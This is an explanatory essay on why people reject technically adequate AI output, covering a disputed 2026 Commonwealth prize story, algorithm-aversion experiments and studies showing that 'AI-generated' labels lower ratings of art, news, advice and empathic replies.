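# Why audiences reject technically adequate machine output, and what the rejection signals

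## What does it mean to reject work that is good enough?

Computer systems now give medical and financial advice, write stories and reports, and make pictures and music. On some of these tasks their output matches or beats that of competent people, at least by the measures researchers and institutions use. Many people still reject it. They prefer a person's forecast to a more accurate one from a statistical model, or they rate a poem lower once they learn a program wrote it. Psychologists, marketing researchers and computer scientists have studied this reaction in experiments. Philosophers of art have long argued over the related question of whether a picture loses anything when it turns out to be a forgery.

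An audience may reject a technically adequate story because it has a fault that the judges' measure missed, or because of who or what they believe wrote it. The difference matters to developers of AI systems because they can train a model to avoid a fault, but they can't give a story a human author by changing its sentences.

### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

A literary prize supplied an unusually public example in 2026. The Commonwealth Foundation has run the Commonwealth Short Story Prize since 2012 for unpublished stories of 2,000 to 5,000 words by citizens of Commonwealth countries. According to the foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026), readers assess the entries anonymously over several rounds and pass a longlist of 200 to a chair and five judges. In 2026, the field narrowed from 7,806 entries to 200, then to 25, then to five regional winners (The Free Press,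 2026).

The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad and Tobago. The story is about a poor farmer who plans to kill his wife. Sharma Taylor, the judge for the region, called its language "sublime—precise yet richly evocative" in the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*. *Granta*, a British literary magazine, published the five winning stories online on 12 May.

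Six days later the AI researcher Nabeel Qureshi wrote on social media that ChatGPT had generated the story, and pointed to its many sentences of the form "Not X, not Y, but Z". Another user ran the text through a detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage. Pangram, which makes the detector, says it rated the story 100 per cent AI-generated. According to Newswav (2026), which reprinted a report from *The Independent*, Grammarly's tool agreed with Pangram's, but GPTZero classed the story as "entirely human" and QuillBot put the likelihood of AI authorship at zero. *Granta* asked the chatbot Claude, which answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude is a general-purpose chatbot, so its answer did little to settle a question on which purpose-built detectors disagreed. The magazine's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, seems to have recognised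 that the question remained open. Gibbs and Coto (2026), in *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago who won prize*, quote her as saying that "perhaps we never will know".

Nazir denied the charge, arguing that detectors produce false positives on highly polished human prose (quoted in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code*, 2026). He also told *The Observer* that chronic illness keeps him from typing at length and that he writes by dictation. The Foundation declined to use detection software, citing concerns about consent and ownership of unpublished work, and spent a month on other evidence. The director-general's statement, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026), describes interviews with all five regional winners and an examination of working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. The Foundation said it was satisfied that AI had not written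 the winning stories, and on 30 June it made Nazir the overall winner. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported the award and the clearance on the same day. In December, NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) still reported that a review had found the allegations unfounded.

The allegation is therefore unproved, and the Foundation, which looked at the drafts, rejected it. A sceptic can fairly object that the Foundation was reviewing its own prize, but the evidence for the allegation is mainly the results of two detectors, which two others contradicted, and readers' ear for style. The allegation still did damage. *Granta* ended an arrangement that dated from the prize's first year (Kejera, 2026, *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*), and the Foundation postponed opening the 2027 competition until January so that it could revise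 its rules.

Between 12 and 18 May, readers formed a new belief about where the story came from, though its text had not changed. The judges had read it as human work because every entrant confirms that the submission is their own. Readers who arrived after Qureshi's post read it as possible machine work.

Different people praised and attacked the story, so this is not a natural experiment on the power of that belief. Some of the critics would probably have disliked it under any byline. Marlon James, the Jamaican novelist and Booker Prize winner, told his readers to "Forget AI for a second" and objected to a simile in which a girl "smiled like sunrise over a sink". That objection does not depend on who wrote the line. It is harder to tell how much the suspicion of AI affected the Trinidadian writer Kevin Jared Hosein, a former regional winner. He found that the story's metaphors did nothing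 for its characters, and added that he always finds AI stories "floaty". He may not know himself whether he would have judged the metaphors so harshly in April, before anyone had mentioned AI.

### Good enough by what measure

Work is technically adequate when it is as good as competent human work on the measure in use. For a forecast or a diagnosis, the measure is usually accuracy. For an essay, it may be a rubric, which lists criteria and the marks for each. For a story or a picture, it is often blind rating, in which people judge the work without knowing who or what made it. A text can therefore be adequate on one measure but not on another.

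The prize's standard was fairly demanding. At least seven people read each winning story, by Farook's account, and they chose five from nearly eight thousand. "The Serpent in the Grove" was technically adequate by that standard, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The quarrel that followed helps show what such a standard can leave out.

Judges may call work good enough because they have stopped seeing its faults. The critic Lina Abushouk, quoted in Global Voices, argued that the panel's praise had become "entirely decorative", a stock of phrases about sensory detail and melodic voice that had no connection to the sentences on the page. She argued that the conventions of "authentic" postcolonial prose are now so fixed that a language model can reproduce them convincingly. If she is right, a story can win by fitting the formula, and winning is weaker evidence of quality than it seems. By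 the same argument, the style does not prove that a machine wrote the story, because a human writer can follow a formula too. James O'Sullivan, who writes about the computational study of literary style, saw several traits common in the writing of current language models in the story the panel praised, but added that formulaic fiction had won awards before.

Measuring works one at a time also misses sameness across many works. A phrase that seems fresh in one story becomes tiresome after a reader has seen it in fifty others. Jarrel de Matas, who teaches health humanities at the University of Texas Medical Branch, told Global Voices that if you ask ChatGPT a hundred things, "it will say 99 in the same way". He exaggerates, but someone who spends hours a day with a chatbot reads a short story with that experience in mind, and a panel member without it may see nothing wrong.

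Readers may also care about a work's provenance, meaning who or what made it and how. Nazir told the Commonwealth Foundation that his story began in childhood, on walks to school past rum shops where cane workers gathered. A reader who values the story partly as a record by someone who was there values a fact that is not in the text. When an acquaintance asked the *Global Voices* reporter whether a good story would be any less good if a machine turned out to have written it, she said yes, because it would lack "the authenticity of the human experience".

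Blind rating deliberately hides who or what made a work. Its defenders think this removes a distraction, while people who share the reporter's view think it discards part of what they came for. They disagree about whether a work's origin is part of its value, and the answer surely depends on the kind of work. A weather forecast is valuable almost entirely for its accuracy, but a memoir by someone who never lived fails as a memoir, however well it is written.

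### Judgement, label and suspicion

People reject machines in three different situations. The evidence differs in each, and so does the cost of a mistake.

In one kind of case, a person has to choose whose judgement to rely on. For example, a manager may have one sales forecast from a colleague and another from a program. Such questions usually have a right answer, so a researcher can check whose judgement was closer to it and measure any accuracy lost by the choice. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people choose human judgement even though the algorithm performs as well or better. Experiments have found both this and its opposite.

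In some cases, the audience has been told that a machine made the work. Work such as a painting has no right answer to check against, so researchers can instead measure how this information affects ratings, prices or willingness to read on. In many experiments, an AI label lowers them.

The prize belongs to the remaining situation, in which nobody has told readers anything reliable about the source and they infer it from the work. A wrong inference can harm a human author, and NPR describes several writers who faced accusations of using AI in 2026. O'Sullivan worries that the writers most at risk are those whose prose resembles a model's for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Suspicion also makes it harder than a plain label does to separate readers' judgement of the style from their beliefs about the source. Global Voices counted about 28 dashes in the 3,385 words of Nazir's story.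 A reader may dislike the prose because so many dashes are irritating, or may take them as a sign of a machine and think less of the story for that reason. A low opinion of the story does not reveal which reaction produced it.

### Separating the work from its label

An experimenter can change the stated source of a story while keeping the wording the same, which was not possible with the prize. In the usual two-by-two design, the experimenter collects stories by people and stories by a model, then assigns readers to them at random. Half the readers of each kind of story hear that a person wrote it, and the other half hear that an AI did. Half of the labels are false, so the experimenter has to explain the deception afterwards.

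The ratings below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 7, to show how the arithmetic works.

| Invented mean ratings | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| AI text | 6.2 | 5.5 |

The content effect is how much the score changes when the text changes but the label stays the same. The AI text scores 0.2 higher than the human text under the human label and 0.1 higher under the AI label, so the average content effect is +0.15. The label effect is how much the score changes when the stated source changes but the text stays the same. Switching the label from human to AI lowers the human text's score by 0.6 and the AI text's score by 0.7. The average label effect is therefore −0.65, and a negative effect like this is called a label penalty.

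Outside a laboratory, people mostly see honest labels, so they compare human work labeled as human, rated 6.0, with AI work labeled as AI, rated 5.5. The difference of −0.50 is the sum of the text effect, +0.15, and the label effect, −0.65. This sum is exact for any four ratings because each effect is an average over the two orders in which the text and label can be changed, and both orders produce the same total. Here, changing the text first gives +0.2 and then −0.7, while changing the label first gives −0.6 and then +0.1.

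In this example, the ordinary comparison hides that readers slightly preferred the AI text. A magazine that surveyed its readers about correctly labelled stories would conclude that the AI stories were worse. A developer who trusted that conclusion would look for a weakness in the AI prose, even though it was no weaker than the human prose. If both labels were swapped, the AI text would score 0.8 higher than the human text.

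The content effect depends on which texts the study uses. An experimenter who picks the best of twenty machine drafts will get a different figure from one who doesn't select among drafts. All four cells also state a source, so a blind rating would need a third column with no stated source, and readers might still guess. In a real study, the small gap between the two penalties, 0.6 and 0.7, could be noise. It could also mean that the AI label led people to read more closely and find real faults in the AI text, in which case part of the label effect would reflect the quality of the work.

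A label effect of −0.65 also does not show whether the readers were being unfair, because someone who assumes that machine prose must be shallow may lower their ratings by the same amount as someone who simply wants to hear from another person.

The Commonwealth case cannot fill in such a table, because different people judged the story under each belief about its source, and which row it belongs in is disputed.

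### Why the difference matters in training

Developers use people's choices to shape their models, most directly in preference training. A model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person or another AI system picks the better one. Over many thousands of such choices, developers adjust the model to make answers like the chosen ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. The record of a choice often doesn't include the reason for it. One judge may reject a story because its similes are empty, and another because it sounds like a machine. Both rejections look the same in the data, though only the complaint about the similes shows how to write a better story.

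## When do people prefer a human's judgement to a better algorithm's?

People who choose a person's forecast over a program's often give up some accuracy. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as university grades and parole violations better than people did. A later review of 136 studies, cited in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), found that formulas outperformed people by 10 per cent on average. In most of the early research, "algorithm" means a formula of this kind, which combines a few facts about each case in the same way every time.

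### After an algorithm makes a mistake

Dietvorst and colleagues studied when people refuse an algorithm's help. In their first study, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about a real former student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile, meaning the share of classmates the student had outperformed. A statistical model also predicted percentiles from the same facts.

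One group of participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off each one was. A second group saw the model's forecasts beside the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students, which paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. In some later studies, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers instead of making forecasts about students. In some, they chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's instead of their own.

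The model was more accurate in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90 to 97 per cent larger in forecasts about states. Yet in the four studies that varied what people had seen, those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, and they mostly bet on the human. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters, 83 per cent saw the model do better overall. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who knew nothing about its record, although in one study the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

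Dietvorst and colleagues explain this by saying that people forgive their own mistakes more readily than a model's. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. People who had seen only their own mistakes had almost as much confidence in themselves as the control group did.

Some loss of confidence in the model was justified, because people had expected far too much of it. In the largest study, the control group expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states at exactly the right rank, but it managed only six. They expected to get about 17 exactly right themselves and would have got about two. It was still a mistake to bet on human forecasts instead, because they were even less accurate than the model's.

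Participants may also have had trouble seeing that the model was more accurate. On the students, the model missed by about 23 percentiles on average and people by about 27, a difference that is easy to overlook across 15 cases without a running total. That can't be the whole explanation, since the effect also appeared with the states, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. But experience with feedback reduced algorithm aversion in work by Filiz and colleagues, as participants learned how the algorithm compared with them (cited in Irlenbusch, 2026, *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics).

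### Letting people adjust the forecast

In those experiments, people had to rely on the algorithm entirely or not at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether more people would use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that the model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent chose to use them. The share rose to 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

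People were more likely to accept a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 people online, 47 per cent accepted a model they couldn't change. When they could move its forecasts by up to ten, five or two percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 per cent accepted it, respectively. People allowed two percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.3 on average.

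A third study checked whether this goodwill would survive bad news. Participants made ten forecasts, learned how large their average error had been, and chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80 per cent chose to use the model in some way. The average errors in the second round depended on the method they picked:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
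|---|---|
| Model, with adjustments of up to ten percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

People picked these methods themselves, so differences between the people may explain part of the pattern. However, the kind of adjustment they were offered was random, and those offered limited adjustments did better than those offered unlimited ones. The small gap between the top two rows could be due to chance, so limited adjustment did not measurably reduce accuracy, and it led many people to accept a model they would otherwise have refused.

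The appeal of being able to adjust a forecast may have little to do with machines. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an algorithm's forecasts and others another person's, describing both as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The option to adjust the forecasts raised acceptance by a similar amount in both cases, from 21 to 41 per cent for the human's and from 46 to 69 per cent for the algorithm's. People seem to dislike handing over a decision completely, whether to a person or an algorithm. When the forecasts could not be adjusted, about twice as many participants accepted the algorithm's as accepted the human's, despite the same stated accuracy.

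### Preferring advice because it comes from an algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the same preference in experiments that held the advice fixed. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds (the real weight was 164), and could revise their guess. Half were told that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took that average.

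The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. The average was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from "other people". At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm label and to 149 with the human one. The algorithm label made guesses more accurate because the advice was almost perfect. People also relied more on advice labelled as an algorithm's when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they guessed how attractive and amusing one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers, recruited largely through a society for the study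 of decision making, to predict the result of this last experiment, and on average they predicted that people would rely more on the human advice.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model or were indifferent until they had watched it perform. Some apparent distrust of machines is ordinary confidence in one's own opinion. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88 per cent chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66 per cent chose it over themselves.

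These experiments mostly compared algorithms with anonymous members of the public, so they don't show that people would prefer a formula to their doctor. Even though participants preferred the algorithm, they relied on it too little. In one version, they learned that it had averaged 314 people's guesses. They should have more or less abandoned their own guess, but they moved only about a third of the way towards the average.

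Experts changed their forecasts even less in response to advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same questions to 70 people who worked in US national security and to 301 members of the public. The professionals largely ignored the advice, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. When it was, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The comparison used only three questions, about electric car sales, cyber sanctions and Brexit, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

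### Tasks that seem to need a person

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) report in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Their evidence came from four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. The impression of subjectivity is also easy to change. In one study, they ran two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm, and people clicked more often on the one claiming that objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose a partner (Boston University, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*). Clicks show interest in the advice but don't measure its quality.

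Logg's participants, by contrast, accepted an algorithm's help with romance, but they were predicting a stranger's reactions, and their own preferences were not involved. Choosing your own partner is different, partly because you are the authority on what you like.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) argue in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* that patients are reluctant to rely on medical AI because they believe a machine will overlook what is unique about them, a concern the paper calls uniqueness neglect. There is some sign of the same belief in Dietvorst's first paper, where participants thought a person was better than the model at treating each student individually, but didn't think so about US states.

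A patient who wants to be "treated as an individual" may be worried about accuracy, because a formula uses only the facts somebody chose to give it, while a doctor can notice a limp or ask another question. But a formula can take many individual facts into account, and it weighs them consistently, an advantage that Dietvorst's participants recognised. The patient may also want somebody's attention, which a more accurate diagnosis doesn't provide. The two motives are easy to confuse because patients would describe both in the same words.

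### What the pooled studies find

Several large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, now cover this question. They usually report d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). If people rate advisers on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of 0.50 is a difference of three-quarters of a point. If the scores also follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of people in the higher-scoring group are above the other group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

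Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They sorted situations by whether people see the AI as more capable than a human and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred the AI when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27). In all other situations, they preferred the human (d = −0.50). On a seven-point scale, those are differences of about 0.4 and 0.75 points. A release from one researcher's university, MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI because they feel the decision depends on their own circumstances.

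Unsurprisingly, people prefer the adviser they think is more capable, but capability isn't enough when a task seems personal. The −0.50 includes situations in which people believed, perhaps correctly, that the AI was worse, so it isn't a measure of irrationality.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found a smaller average aversion, d = −0.21, across 440 effect sizes from 76,142 consumers. They argue that resistance depends heavily on context and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The effects were smaller in more realistic experiments. They also shrank over time, and were close to zero in the most recent years for judgements of competence or performance. People responded more negatively to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, also found a small, declining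 reluctance across 287 effect sizes. The three teams reviewed much the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a body, whereas Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms. The results may conflict because the first team studied consumers' responses in general and the second studied choices between AI and humans. Neither result alone is a sound basis for designing a product.

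People's preferences also depend on whether they have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only judge advice, from decision-makers, who must accept or refuse it. Bystanders rated human and AI advice about equally. Decision-makers preferred human advice, though less so when the matter had little to do with them personally. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behaviour. Praise for an AI's health plan in a survey is therefore a poor guide to how many people will follow it.

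These averages also hide differences between people. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm, across a range of settings, split about equally. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others kept their original preference.

### When is distrust a mistake?

Dietvorst and colleagues wrote in their subtitle that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms, and the word was fair for their laboratory experiments. Participants' bonuses depended only on accuracy, they had the same facts as the model, and most of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In the first study, participants' own forecasts earned them $1.38 on average, while the model's would have earned them $1.78. Outside the laboratory, what looks like the same preference for a human can be sensible.

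One reason people prefer a human's judgement is that they rarely know how an algorithm fails. A patient told that a program is right 95 per cent of the time can't tell whether its mistakes are random or concentrated among patients like her. The figure may come from the company selling the program, or from a hospital with different patients. It is reasonable for her to wait for better evidence, provided she also asks about the doctor's record, because human judgement has unknown weaknesses too and people easily forget them when the judgement is familiar.

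Responsibility also affects whether people accept an algorithm's advice. Allen and Choudhury, whose work Irlenbusch reviews, found more algorithm aversion among experienced workers, who felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. If a doctor will be blamed for a program's error and can't check its reasoning, her caution may be rational for her even when it makes her diagnoses slightly worse. The remedy in that case is to change who bears the blame. A patient may also give up a little accuracy to have someone answerable for the result. But a machine's lack of accountability can also appeal to the person making the decision. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated a task were punished less for a bad outcome if a machine had failed, with no comparable reduction if a human had failed.

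People most often defend human judgement by saying that the case at hand is unusual, and sometimes they are right. A driver who can see that a bridge is closed should ignore directions from a route planner that doesn't know about the closure. In a study of loan decisions by Wang and colleagues, also covered in Irlenbusch's survey, people improved on an algorithm when they corrected its bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information.

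It is hard to recognise the cases in which a person should overrule a better algorithm. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* points out that if anyone could predict these exceptions systematically, developers could use that knowledge to improve the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person in 80. If she overrules it in only five cases, because she has a fact it lacks and it is wrong in all five, the total rises to 95. If she overrules it in 30 ordinary cases because they feel special, she gets about 24 right where the algorithm would have got about 27, and the total falls to 87. Unlimited adjustment did similar damage in Dietvorst's third study. A specific missing fact is therefore a better reason to depart from an algorithm than a general feeling of being an exception, which almost everybody can have.

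People also trust algorithms too much. Irlenbusch reports that participants in experiments by Chevrier and colleagues were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result. He also cites a study by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed an AI's advice even when it contradicted the information in front of them. He argues for calibrated reliance, which means using a system where it improves decisions and holding back where it is unreliable.

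Some methods of reducing aversion to algorithms are doubtful because they could raise the use of a bad algorithm as easily as a good one. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments that tried to reduce aversion. The overall effect was 0.23, in units similar to Cohen's d, and changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. Two of the promising methods have this weakness: telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. The case for letting people make limited adjustments to the algorithm's output is better, because Dietvorst and colleagues measured accuracy as well as use, and both increased.

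## What changes when people are told that a machine made something?

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) to measure how an AI label affects readers. Queneau, a French writer, told one dull anecdote, about a quarrel on a bus, in ninety-nine styles. Haverals and Martin took thirty of these versions in English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and a Cockney version, and asked GPT-4 to rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same thirty styles. They gave the model one short instruction for each style and kept everything it produced except stray remarks to the user.

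### Swapping the labels

The 556 readers each compared five pairs of passages and, from each pair, chose the passage that better matched the named style. Some readers saw no author labels. Others saw the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The rest saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name. Thirteen AI models made the same comparisons.

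| Share choosing GPT-4's passage (per cent) | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 readers | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| 13 AI models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |

Readers who saw no labels slightly preferred GPT-4's passages, so by this measure its writing was technically adequate. True labels removed that preference, and false labels increased it.

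The last column measures the label effect more cleanly than a comparison between labels and no labels. Adding labels also reveals that the experiment is about AI and gives readers something besides the text to judge by. People took about 116 seconds to reach a verdict without labels and about 90 with them. But readers who saw true labels and readers who saw swapped ones had the same passages and the same two labels, and only the pairing differed. The 13.7-point difference between them must therefore come from the pairing, apart from chance variation. Averaging the two groups cancels out the effect of the pairing and gives about 54.7 per cent, almost exactly the figure for readers who saw no labels.

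The effect on human readers may be somewhat inflated, because one label named Queneau, a celebrated author, and some readers may have deferred to him more than to humans in general. The question was also narrow, since a reader can think a passage fits the style and still dislike it. And the label may matter less when readers can check the work themselves. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine. Of the readers who saw true labels, 12 out of 31 still chose that version, but only 6 out of 33 did when it carried Queneau's name. These samples are too small to prove much, but there is no sign in them that a human label excused the mistake.

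The labels affected the AI models' judgments two and a half times as strongly as the readers', and each of the thirteen models showed a larger effect than the human average. Queneau's fame can't explain this, because the effect was about as large when Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with a label that credited the machine's passage to "an award-winning AI". In a second experiment, fourteen models judged passages written by the same fourteen models, and the label effect was 25.8 points.

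The models also had to explain their choices, and their reasons often changed with the labels. GPT-4o Mini praised Queneau's science fiction version for its "imaginative setting" when the labels were true, but called the same passage "less grounded in the science fiction context" when they were swapped. Across the second experiment, when a model discussed whether the passages kept to a formal rule under both sets of labels, it reversed its argument about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for arguments about clarity. The models wrote their reasons after choosing, so these may be justifications that reveal little about how they chose.

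Haverals and Martin suspect that models pick up this preference from what people write about AI and from preference training, but they did not test either explanation. They ran the experiments in the first half of 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Still, many developers now use models to grade creative writing, and it would be prudent not to tell the grader whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

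### Pictures, news and research summaries

In the best-known experiments on pictures, *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people thirty paintings from Artbreeder, an AI image generator, and credited each one at random to a human or an AI. People rated the paintings credited to humans higher on all four questions. The effect was small for how much they liked a painting (d = 0.17) and how beautiful they found it (0.22), and larger for how profound it seemed (0.47) and how much money they thought it would be worth (0.61).

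The label therefore had little effect on how much people enjoyed looking at a painting, and a much larger effect on what they thought it meant and what it might sell for. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* reports a similar pattern for human art, where information about the artist or the artist's intentions increases non-experts' understanding and interest more than their pleasure. An experimenter who asks only whether people like a picture could easily conclude that its source hardly matters.

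Each participant in the painting experiment saw both labels, which makes it easier to guess what the researchers are testing, and nobody had to pay the prices they named. The experiment also measured only the label effect, because every painting came from an AI. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to the content effect. Participants saw pairs of artworks, one by a human and one by the image generator DALL·E 2, and tended to prefer the AI's. Evidently, people can like the content of AI pictures even though the label lowers their ratings. Labels matter for music too. Haverals and Martin cite experiments by Shank and colleagues in which listeners found a composition less moving or skilful if they believed a machine had composed it.

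Researchers who study news mainly ask whether people believe it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested this in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, using a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Random samples are rare in this field, where most researchers rely on volunteers from online panels. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every citizen, laid out like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, and people's interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale.

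These effects are small, and unfamiliarity with AI may explain some of the first. When Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. A random half of the sample read a short explanation of the technology before the article, and for them the label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller. So the penalty may well have shrunk since 2024 as people have got used to AI, though a single survey can't confirm this.

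*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found a similar penalty among 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". Altay and Gilardi attribute the penalty to people assuming that a machine had done the whole job with nobody checking it. If they are right, a newsroom that uses AI for a first draft and has an editor verify every line would lose trust because readers assume a process it doesn't use, and a more precise label might recover some of that trust.

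In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), an AI label affected people's opinion of the author more than their opinion of the text. The study's 1,641 participants read human-written news, travel, health or joke items credited to a human, a human with AI assistance or an AI. When the credit mentioned AI, people were less satisfied, thought less effort had gone into the item and considered its creator less qualified, but they rated its originality, trustworthiness and presentation about the same. This fits other researchers' finding that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted somewhat less.

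Sometimes a label goes with higher ratings. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, recruited 69 readers with expertise in machine learning and showed them abstracts, the short summaries that open research papers. Each abstract came in three versions. The paper's authors had written one, a small language model had written another from the full paper, and the third was the authors' version after the model had edited it. About half of the readers knew which version they were reading, and the others had to guess. Average trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, was as follows:

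| Version of the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew the source and saw all three versions together picked the edited one 55 per cent of the time. Readers who had to guess the source showed no clear preference.

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness about AI is a source of trust. They may be right, but knowing the source raised trust in the wholly AI-written abstracts by only 0.03, so most of the gain went to versions that a human had written. The readers who had to guess the source also spent some effort looking for signs of a machine, which may have made them judge everything they read more harshly. The sample was also small, and every participant had personally used language models.

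Telling people that a human worked with the AI doesn't always improve their ratings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice with one of three labels: human, AI, or both together. They found the advice more empathic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) under the human label than under the AI label, and rated it no better under the joint label than under the AI label. The label didn't affect how easy they found the advice to understand. Perhaps researchers assume that an author who used a model to tidy an abstract still did the research, while patients suspect that a doctor who consulted one may have left the medical judgment to it.

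### Replies to people in distress

Part of what a consoling message offers is that somebody cares, so writing one ought to be a hard test for a machine. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received replies about emotional situations in their own lives. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers credited some of them to humans. People rated the replies credited to humans as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The result held across language models and reply lengths. The difference came mostly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, where a reader has most reason to ask whether anyone actually feels them. People also rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected, without being prompted, that its author had used AI.

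A good enough reply can make up for being labelled as AI. In an experiment reported in *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people generally felt more heard after an AI's reply than after a human's, but less heard when they believed the reply came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarizes the experiment as finding that people felt equally heard by both when the replies were accurately labelled. The advantage of the AI's content was about the same size as the penalty from its label.

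### Preferring humans or disliking machines?

If people prefer work labelled human to work labelled AI, they could be marking the machine down or marking the human up. The choices between Queneau and GPT-4 can't show which, because each pair carried both labels, so anything that helped one passage hurt the other. Separating the two explanations requires a group that sees no label.

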